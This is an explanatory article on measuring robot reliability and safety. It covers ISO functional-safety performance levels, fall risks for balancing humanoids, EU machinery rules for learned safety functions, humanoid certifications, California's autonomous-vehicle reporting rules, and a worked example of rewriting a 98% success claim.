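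Suppose each of two independent channels fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average. If nobody checks them, a failed channel goes unnoticed as long as the other works, and the chance that both fail over 20 years of continuous running is 68%. But if an automatic test checks both channels every 24 hours and keeps the robot switched off until someone repairs any fault, both will fail between two tests only about once in 400 million hours.

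ISO 13849-1 sorts the designs of safety functions into categories. Category 2 allows a single channel if the machine tests it often, normally at least 100 times for every time the safety function is needed. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. Category 4 also requires that a build-up of undetected faults not disable it.

The calculation for two channels assumes that they fail independently. If 2% of failures disabled both channels at once, both would be out of action about once in 5 million hours, 80 times as often as the calculation predicts. Hauke and colleagues see a major benefit in building the channels from different technology. But if two different ordinary controllers share a power supply, a voltage spike could still disable both unless the designer takes additional measures.

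### The rules for industrial robots

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, applies this method to robot arms and their surroundings. ISO published a new edition in February 2025. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots for a particular job.

The division matters because a robot's safety depends on what it is doing. An arm that can safely bump into someone while holding a sponge can't do so while holding a knife. ISO (2025) therefore treats the robot as an incomplete machine in its summary of Part 1. The integrator has to assess the gripper, the workpiece, the fence and everything else within reach. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 2 also lists what the integrator must give the customer, including a handbook that explains the whole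 cell, its intended use and its limits.

The new edition divides robots into two classes. Class I robots can do little harm, so their safety functions usually need only PL b, according to IBF Solutions, a company that sells software for machinery compliance. Manufacturers must measure these robots' maximum force with a specified test, which ANSI, the US standards institute, lists among the main changes. Most industrial robots are in Class II and have stricter requirements. By default, the previous edition required industrial robots' safety functions to meet PL d and to keep working after any single fault.

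Part 2 now also includes the rules for robots that work beside people without a fence. IBF Solutions lists three ways of doing this. One is hand-guided control, where a person moves the robot directly. Another is speed and separation monitoring, where sensors track how close people are and the robot slows or stops before anyone can touch it. The Neuromeka robot that soldered motor cables slowed and stopped for workers in a similar way.

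The required distance depends on how quickly the robot can stop. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 meters per second and the robot needs half a second to detect them and halt, the person covers 80 centimeters in that time. A humanoid walking towards the person at 1.2 meters per second could cover up to another 60 centimeters.

The third way, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its force. ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification that Part 2 absorbed, set a limit for each part of the body. A robot could press on a hand or a chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and on a face with up to 65 newtons. The integrator has to check the forces in the real application, with the gripper and workpiece used there.

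All these rules protect people, and none of them requires the robot to finish its task, so an arm that kept dropping plates could still meet every force limit.

### Why a 90% robot can be safer than a 99.9% robot

A success rate is the share of attempts in which a robot finishes its task, while a performance level limits the hourly rate at which a safety function may stop protecting people. Neither can be converted into the other, because most task failures endanger nobody and a robot can injure someone while completing its task.

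A robot that succeeds less often can be much safer, as this invented example shows. Two robots each attempt 24 cycles an hour, the average at BMW. For both, one in every 1,000 failed cycles swings the arm into the spot where a worker is standing. The first robot succeeds 99.9% of the time and has no safety functions. The second succeeds 90% of the time, but a scanner stops it whenever someone is within reach. This stop function fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a daily test finds the fault an average of 12 hours later.

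| | 99.9% success, no protective stop | 90% success, with protective stop |
|---|---|---|
| Failed cycles | One every 42 hours | 2.4 an hour |
| Failures that would swing the arm at the worker | One every 42,000 hours | One every 420 hours |
| Swings that hit the worker | One every 42,000 hours | One every 35 million hours |

The less capable robot is about 800 times safer. The example assumes that the scanner sees everyone and that the robot always stops in time, but even if the stop failed for one person in 1,000, the 90% robot would still be about ten times safer.

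Separate safety functions also help when the policy changes. Retraining a policy weakens the evidence from its old trials, but the scanner, the safety controller and their calculated failure rates can stay the same, as long as the new policy doesn't make the robot faster or stronger than the safety functions allow for.

A robot's ordinary reliability can still affect what a safety standard requires. Under the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, a designer who can show that a dangerous event is unlikely may lower the required performance level by one step, for example from d to c. Hauke and colleagues list reliability data for the machine's normal controls and the accident record of comparable machines as supporting evidence. They also warn about software errors and new components that have had little practical use.

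A company could try to use a policy's record for this purpose, but it would have to show how often the policy makes dangerous movements, and a success rate of 99.9% doesn't measure that. Even a convincing record would lower the requirement by only one level and could not replace the protective stop.

### When stopping doesn't make a robot safe

Hauke and colleagues point out that a machine can be dangerous without power if gravity can pull part of it or its load down, as on a vertical lift, though designers usually assume otherwise. Such machines need extra protection, such as a mechanical brake that engages when the power fails. The standard also lets designers define separate safety functions for when the power is on and when it is off. On the paper cutter, switching off the power would leave a trapped hand under the blade, so springs push the blade back up.

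An emergency stop that cuts the power could make a balancing humanoid fall on someone. Figure 03, at 61 kilograms, weighs about 600 newtons. If its full weight came to rest on a person's chest, the force would be more than four times the 140 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allowed, without counting the impact.

A factory can keep a falling robot from hurting people with a fence, as long as the fence is strong enough and stands farther away than the robot can reach when it falls. BMW says it used barriers for the Figure robot at Spartanburg. A fall behind a suitable barrier is still a task failure and may require an expensive repair.

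Without a fence, the robot needs a safer way to stop, such as crouching or sitting down before its motors switch off. The robot needs power, working sensors and balance software until it is down, so all of these become part of the safety function. If the balance software is a learned policy, the safety function depends on how reliable that policy is. A robot that loses its balance once in 1,000 hours might seem dependable to its owner, but that is 1,000 times as often as a PL d safety function is allowed to fail.

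Stopping also doesn't help once the robot has created a hazard outside its own body. If it has spilled oil on the floor or left a burner on, even a perfect protective stop leaves the hazard in place. In these cases, people's safety depends on the robot finishing the task. If robots in 100,000 homes each cooked one meal a day and left a burner on once in 10,000 meals, they would leave ten burners on every day.

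A separate device can sometimes provide the protection. A stove that switches itself off when a pan overheats works even if the robot's policy fails to turn off the burner, and engineers can test and certify the stove separately. But a home contains too many hazards for each to have its own automatic safeguard, and some, such as a wet floor or a toy on the stairs, can't be switched off.

### The missing standard for balancing robots

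No finished ISO standard covers these risks for industrial humanoids. The proposal to write one, available from the British manufacturing technology trade association MTA, explains why. ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that have to balance actively. ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply in industry.

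The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025 and is now a committee draft, which ISO lists as out for consultation among the committee's members. It still has to pass a wider vote before publication. DIN, the German standards institute, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard.

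Once finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs. For homes, ISO refers manufacturers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. ISO published that standard for personal care robots in 2014, before companies were selling general-purpose humanoids for housework. It later began revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly.

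Research has similar gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer covered standards or cybersecurity. The review also found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. An October 2026 interview with the safety expert Jens Müller makes the same point in its title, *Wir haben die Roboter, aber noch nicht alle Spielregeln* ("We have the robots, but not yet all the rules"; Christa, 2026).

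A manufacturer can still assess a humanoid without a dedicated standard. ISO 12100 applies to any machine, so the designer can list falling as a hazard and work out how to reduce the risk. But each company has to decide how to test for falls and how stable the robot must be, and two companies could reach very different answers.

### Europe's new machinery law

The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It sets no success rate either, but several of its requirements are difficult for balancing robots to meet. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over, a power failure must not create a hazard, and an emergency stop must work as fast as possible "without creating additional risks".

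The law doesn't ban humanoids, because it makes some allowance for new technology. An emergency stop may trigger protective movements, which could include a controlled crouch. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one wouldn't reduce the risk. If the state of the art makes it impossible to meet a requirement in full, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

The regulation also requires that the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" not let them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This is easy to apply to a robot that loads sheet metal in one cell, but much harder for a household robot that its maker advertises as able to follow any instruction, since the maker would first have to define the task. The machine must also record data on its safety software's decisions. The manufacturer has to keep these records for a year, but only to show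 to authorities that request them, so buyers won't necessarily see them.

This law may not cover some home robots. It exempts household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and a manufacturer could argue that a humanoid for housework is such an appliance.

Manufacturers can declare for themselves that most machines meet the law, but an independent assessor called a notified body has to check any system that uses self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that manufacturers can't avoid this step. The notified body checks only that system, not the rest of the robot.

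### When a learned model performs the safety function

The rule for self-evolving systems may cover a policy that stops learning before the company sells it. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because training makes a model's behavior hard to predict even if the model never changes again. If Intertek is right, most machine learning in safety functions would need an outside assessment.

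The wording also supports a narrower reading that excludes frozen models. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", but it requires manufacturers to consider hazards that arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behavior, and a frozen model doesn't evolve during that time. Intertek, which sells assessments, has a commercial interest in the broader reading. Its safety argument is still reasonable, because a frozen model can fail to recognize a crawling child just as easily as one that keeps learning.

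Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. By November 2026, the Commission had published four chapters of its guide to the regulation, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. The group writing the guide had not yet agreed on the text about AI in safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide won't be legally binding.

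Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), most of the technical rules for high-risk AI in machinery will now come from the machinery regulation instead of the AI Act. The Commission has to add them by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the machinery regulation starts to apply.

The same law clarifies that an AI system has a safety function under the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Being part of a machine or automating a task isn't enough. A policy that folds towels therefore has no safety function, even if it controls a robot strong enough to break someone's arm. A learned balance controller is harder to classify, because its maker could describe it as a way to walk even though it also keeps the robot from falling on people.

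If a learned model does perform a safety function, its success rate at that function is very important. Suppose a camera system recognizes 99.9% of the people who approach a robot, and one person approaches every hour. The system misses someone once every 1,000 hours on average, which is again 1,000 times too often for PL d. To meet PL d, it could miss no more than one approach in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million approaches without a miss, in conditions that match real use.

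Companies are nonetheless building AI into safety systems. In June 2026, Nvidia announced Halos for Robotics, which combines computer hardware, software, sensors and inspection for robots that work near people, according to Quartz (2026). Nvidia says one part uses cameras mounted around the worksite and AI agents that adjust the robot's behavior. The cameras could detect a person whom the robot's body hides from its own sensors. They could also let the robot slow down early, so that it needs a simpler and better-proven stop less often. If the AI were the only thing preventing a collision, it would need the far stronger evidence that a safety function requires.

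Standards for ordinary guards are also under dispute. According to the European Commission's minutes, France objected in April 2026 that a draft revision of ISO 12100 would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards aren't practical, even though the regulation requires physical barriers. Some participants replied that physical guards shouldn't be the only acceptable solution. The dispute matters for humanoids because a robot that walks around a factory can't stay behind a fixed fence.

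### Which humanoids have safety certificates?

Several companies have announced safety assessments of their humanoids. The Chinese company AiMOGA announced certificates for its robot Mornine in September 2025 (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). AGIBOT, also from China, received certificates for its A3 Ultra a year later (China Money Network, *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026*, 2026). In *Beyond the Hype*, the American company Agility Robotics announced an inspection of its robot Digit.

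| Robot | Who assessed it | What the assessment covered |
|---|---|---|
| Mornine | TÜV Rheinland, a testing company | Machinery safety (mechanical, electrical and functional), radio equipment, cybersecurity |
| A3 Ultra | TÜV Rheinland | Electrical, mechanical and functional safety, radio equipment |
| Digit | A US nationally recognized test laboratory | Field inspection at a customer's warehouse for online orders |

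These are real achievements because an outside organization examined each robot, and most reported success rates have had no such check. AiMOGA also claims that Mornine is the first humanoid with EU certification for both hardware and software.

The announcements can make the certificates sound broader than they are. "Functional safety" means that the assessor looked at safety functions, but the phrase doesn't identify the functions or their performance levels. Radio and cybersecurity certificates have little to do with whether the robot might fall on someone. The CE mark, which products need for sale in the EU, is the manufacturer's statement that the product meets EU law, even when a testing company has helped to check it. Because ISO 25785-1 is unfinished, no humanoid can yet be certified to a published version of it.

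Digit's inspection took place at a working customer site, so it is better evidence about real use than a laboratory test of the robot alone. But a field inspection covers one particular installation. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recognizes the laboratories that do such inspections, but that doesn't mean it has approved the robot. Agility Robotics also states in *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* that it built Digit to comply with ISO 12100, ISO 13849 and ISO 10218. That is a statement about the design, and a buyer would need the assessor's report to know which requirements an outsider checked.

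Digit is also one of the few humanoids with a publicly reported performance level. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that its safety controller includes functions that reach PL d. A buyer still has to ask which functions those are and what the robot does when they activate. For example, a PL d emergency stop that simply cuts the power would stop a standing humanoid very reliably, but the robot would fall each time.

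## What should a reliability report contain?

A reliability report should let readers work out how often a robot would fail in conditions like theirs, how serious those failures would be and how much help the robot would need. A factory buying a robot mainly wants to know how many minutes of help it needs per hour. An insurer has to estimate the cost of claims, which depends on how often harmful failures occur, how much each one costs and how long the robot runs. A regulator looks for rare harm and for signs that a software update has made it more common.

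All of them can use the same basic entries:

- the tasks and the definition of success, fixed before testing
- every trial the company started, with a reason for each one it discarded
- the site, objects and lighting, and which of these the training data covered
- the software version
- the running hours
- every intervention, including remote help
- the failures, sorted by severity, with near misses
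- the uncertainty in each rate

### Three proposals

For researchers comparing policies, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed a robot's behavior write the definition of success and that someone else score the trials, because a second person is more likely to notice when the definition is unclear. They also recommend that the scorer answer yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot hit anything. In their pancake tests, the policy with the lowest success rate had no collisions in 23 trials, while a much more successful one had two in 17.

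Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a sample report that describes failures as well as counting them. It compares two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the other in 14, too close to tell which was better. But the first mostly failed to grasp the bar or dropped it, while the second picked it up every time and sometimes put it in the wrong place. In a warehouse, the second kind of mistake could be much harder to notice. Describing failures takes extra work, but someone usually has to stand by the robot during a test anyway. Their recommendations are less useful to a buyer, because they don't cover running hours, remote help or software updates.

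In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* (2026), Ando of Panasonic proposes adding a "deployment-evidence card" to robotics papers. The card would list the number and type of interventions, the setup time, the software's update status, the safety monitor and the conditions the robot can't handle. Researchers would have to write "not measured" wherever they have no data. This takes almost no effort and stops readers from assuming that a robot passed a test nobody ran. But a company could write "not measured" in every row that might make its robot look bad and still have a complete card.

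Ando also argues that a high success rate shouldn't make up for missing evidence on safety, security or updates. A robot that falls below the minimum on any of these would not be ready for use, however well it did its task. The proposal doesn't set those minimums, and Ando acknowledges that nobody has yet shown on a large scale that such evidence predicts how robots perform in the field. Researchers could test this by checking whether robots with better cards later need fewer interventions.

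A safety case goes further. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, including why the evidence is good enough. For a warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it won't seriously injure anyone in one aisle. Narrower claims, such as that the scanner detects a crouching worker, would support that claim, each with its own evidence. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, is built around such a case and doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

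California now requires a safety case from companies that want to test driverless cars. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains that companies must describe how their evidence supports the case but don't have to submit all of it, because it can be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV may ask outside experts to review the case. It dropped a plan to require a new version within ten business days of any important change, partly because companies found it unclear which changes would count. As a result, the safety case on file can predate the software the cars are running.

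The state also requires test miles, but too few to show that a car is safe. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash only show, with 95% confidence, that such crashes happen less than once every 17,000 miles. If human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, it would take a million miles without one to show that a car does better, so the safety case has to provide the rest of the evidence.

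### Disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to publish how many miles they drove and how often the self-driving mode was switched off, known as a disengagement. The legal definition of a disengagement covered failures of the technology and cases in which safety required the driver to take over. Critics said this definition let companies leave some disengagements out, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*.

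People soon used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. Waymo's figure rose from 5,600 to 11,000, but *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, a blog post, warned that "different teams report different things". The DMV now says that companies had to report every deactivation, including routine ones, but the legal definition is much narrower. Two companies with identical cars could therefore have published very different numbers.

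The ranking also rewarded bad habits. In HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point*, a self-driving truck developer describes a safety driver who avoided taking over when no other traffic was at risk, believing that this helped the company. This raised the truck's miles per disengagement without fixing its problems. Companies could also improve their figures by testing on easier roads, as the law firm Fenwick pointed out in *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*.

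The reports also left out commercial service, which mattered most to the public. The California DMV notes that companies didn't have to report disengagements during that service, so Waymo's paid rides were exempt.

### What replaced them

On 28 April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with several narrower measures and gave companies 120 days to prepare. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives their definitions. The table compares the new measures with the old rule and the federal order on crash reports.

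| Event | When a company has to report it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement (California, old rule) | The technology fails, or safety requires a takeover during testing | Anything during commercial service |
| System failure (California) | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction or degraded performance | Possibly, takeovers to prevent a bad decision when nothing has broken |
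| Immobilization (California) | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Long stops that end without either |
| Hard braking (California) | A test car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more | Braking on roads with limits below 35 miles per hour |
| Crash (federal) | An automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of a crash that caused certain damage or injury | Near misses |

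The new measures are closer to what the public cares about, but the results still depend on how the rules define an immobilized car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such events only from the news and social media. Many of those stops might not count even under the new rules, because a car that eventually drives on by itself doesn't meet the definition of immobilized.

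The "system failure" measure has a similar weakness for learned policies. A policy can steer a car towards a closed lane while every sensor and computer works normally. If the test driver takes over in time, the company has to decide whether the car's performance was "degraded", and another company might decide differently.

The federal order, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, covers the whole country. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, first issued it in 2021 and last amended it in 2025. Companies now have to report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. But they don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so readers can't turn the crash counts into rates. A company with 100 crashes may be safer than one with ten if its cars drive much farther. California now requires mileage as well, which fills this gap within the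 state.

Better record-keeping can also make a company look worse. NHTSA warns that some makers of driver-assistance systems learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, while others receive data from the car almost immediately. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, the 2025 amendment lets these makers leave out a crash in which the car had to be towed if no airbag deployed, nobody died or was taken to hospital, and no pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was hit.

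Driverless cars still have no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), although an independent insurance institute has broadly confirmed Waymo's low crash rate. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government is developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. Robots in factories and homes get much less outside scrutiny.

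### Reporting duties for robots at work and at home

Robot injuries in US workplaces fall under the same rules as other work injuries. Employers have to report a death to OSHA, the workplace safety agency, within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Many also keep a log of less serious injuries. But employers may not know which software version the robot was running, and nobody has to report how many hours the robots ran, so these records can't be used to calculate an injury rate per hour of operation.

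US law requires manufacturers and sellers of home robots to tell the federal product-safety regulator within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The regulator generally has to keep these reports confidential unless a recall or other action follows. Since December 2024, the European Union has required manufacturers to report serious accidents involving consumer products.

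These rules can lead to a recall after a robot has hurt people, but they miss most of the earlier warnings because nobody was injured. For example, a robot may swing its arm through a space where someone stood a moment earlier. The malfunction alleged in the lawsuit against Figure, in which a robot cut a gash into a refrigerator door, is another example if it hurt no one. Some injuries may also never be linked to a robot. If someone trips over a toy that a robot left on the stairs, the hospital will probably record a fall without mentioning the robot.

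A reporting duty modeled on the car rules would cover more. Companies could report running hours, serious near misses and every time a robot fell or had to be rescued, along with the software version. The duty could sensibly start with robots strong or heavy enough to injure someone seriously, because reports of every minor failure, such as a dropped towel, would make the important ones hard to find.

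### Secrecy, cost and targets

Companies have good reasons to keep some records private, because robot logs can contain maps of a customer's factory, details of its work and video of people's homes. But total failures and running hours reveal little about how a policy works, so a company could publish those and show the detailed records only to regulators, insurers and serious buyers. California already allows something similar, since outside experts who review safety cases must keep them confidential.

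Secrecy is a problem when it covers the details readers need most. Under the federal crash order, companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash and whether the car was inside its intended operating conditions. Without these details, an outsider can't tell whether an update caused a problem or has already fixed it.

Regulators also need access to complete recordings. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had shown officials the video but paused it before the dragging.

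Cost is a better reason to skip long tests than to leave information out of a report. Showing a 99.9% success rate takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which a small company may not be able to afford. It can still publish the results of 50 trials with a wide confidence interval. Much of the other information in the report can come from logs. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando suggests tagging each action a model proposes with the model version and site so that investigators can replay an incident.

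Explaining failures takes more work than counting them, because a person has to review them. For this reason, the DMV dropped a plan to make companies describe the cause of every hard-braking event. But causes are often more useful than counts. In 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its self-driving system shutting down. The investigation found that a diagnostic check had mistaken a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's location. This finding led to a fix and a recall of the three affected cars. A reasonable compromise is to explain every harmful failure and a random sample of the others.

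The risk that a measure becomes a target is the hardest to remove, as the truck driver's story shows. If buyers judged robots only by interventions, attendants would have a reason to wait before helping. Publishing several measures together makes waiting less rewarding, because a robot that gets help too late will drop more items and finish fewer jobs. Including outcomes that the company doesn't score itself, such as customer returns and injury claims, also helps. HackerNoon notes that miles per disengagement can still help a company compare software versions under similar conditions. The measure worked badly as a way to rank companies publicly, because they drove on different roads and counted different things.

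### A 98% claim, rewritten

Suppose a company announces that its robot "packs jars with 98% success". The company, the robot and all the numbers below are invented. A fuller version of the claim would be: "In September, our robot packed 93% of 4,000 jars without help at one warehouse. It needed a person about three times an hour, put 36 jars in the wrong box and broke six." The report behind it could look like this:

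| Entry | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Task | Move one jar from a bin to the correct box within 60 seconds, unbroken and without help |
| Test plan | Sent to the buyer on 1 September; testing ran from 7 to 18 September |
| Software | Version 3.2 throughout; customers now receive version 3.3, which has not had this test |
| Conditions | One packing station; 12 kinds of jar, all in the training data; 82 jars wet from cold storage |
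| Trials | 4,000 started, none discarded |
| Success without help | 3,720 (93.0%) |
| Uncertainty | 92.2% to 93.8% if trials are independent; about 91% to 95% after allowing for differences between days |
| Running time | 40 hours over ten days |
| Interventions | 120 remote rescues and 6 visits by a worker: one every 19 minutes, or 3.5 minutes of help per hour |
| Jobs left undone | 118 jars left in the bin, including all 82 wet ones |
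| Hidden mistakes | 36 jars in the wrong box, found by inspection |
| Damage | 6 broken jars, or one in 667 (plausible range: one in 300 to one in 1,800) |
| Injuries and near misses | None, which shows only that they happen less than once every 13 hours |
| Safety function | Protective stop, assessed at PL d by an outside laboratory |
| Not measured | Other warehouses, night shifts, unfamiliar containers |

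The company got its 98% by counting the 120 remote rescues as successes and discarding the 82 wet jars, which gave 3,840 successes in 3,918 trials. Leaving out the wet jars could be fair if the buyer's jars are always dry. The company could then quote the success rate without help, 94.9%, as long as it stated that the figure applies only to dry jars.

The full report also helps the buyer plan. If each robot needs 3.5 minutes of help per hour, one person could look after eight of them in about half of each hour. The 36 jars in the wrong box may be a bigger problem than all the rescues, because without inspection each robot would send out a wrong order about every 67 minutes.
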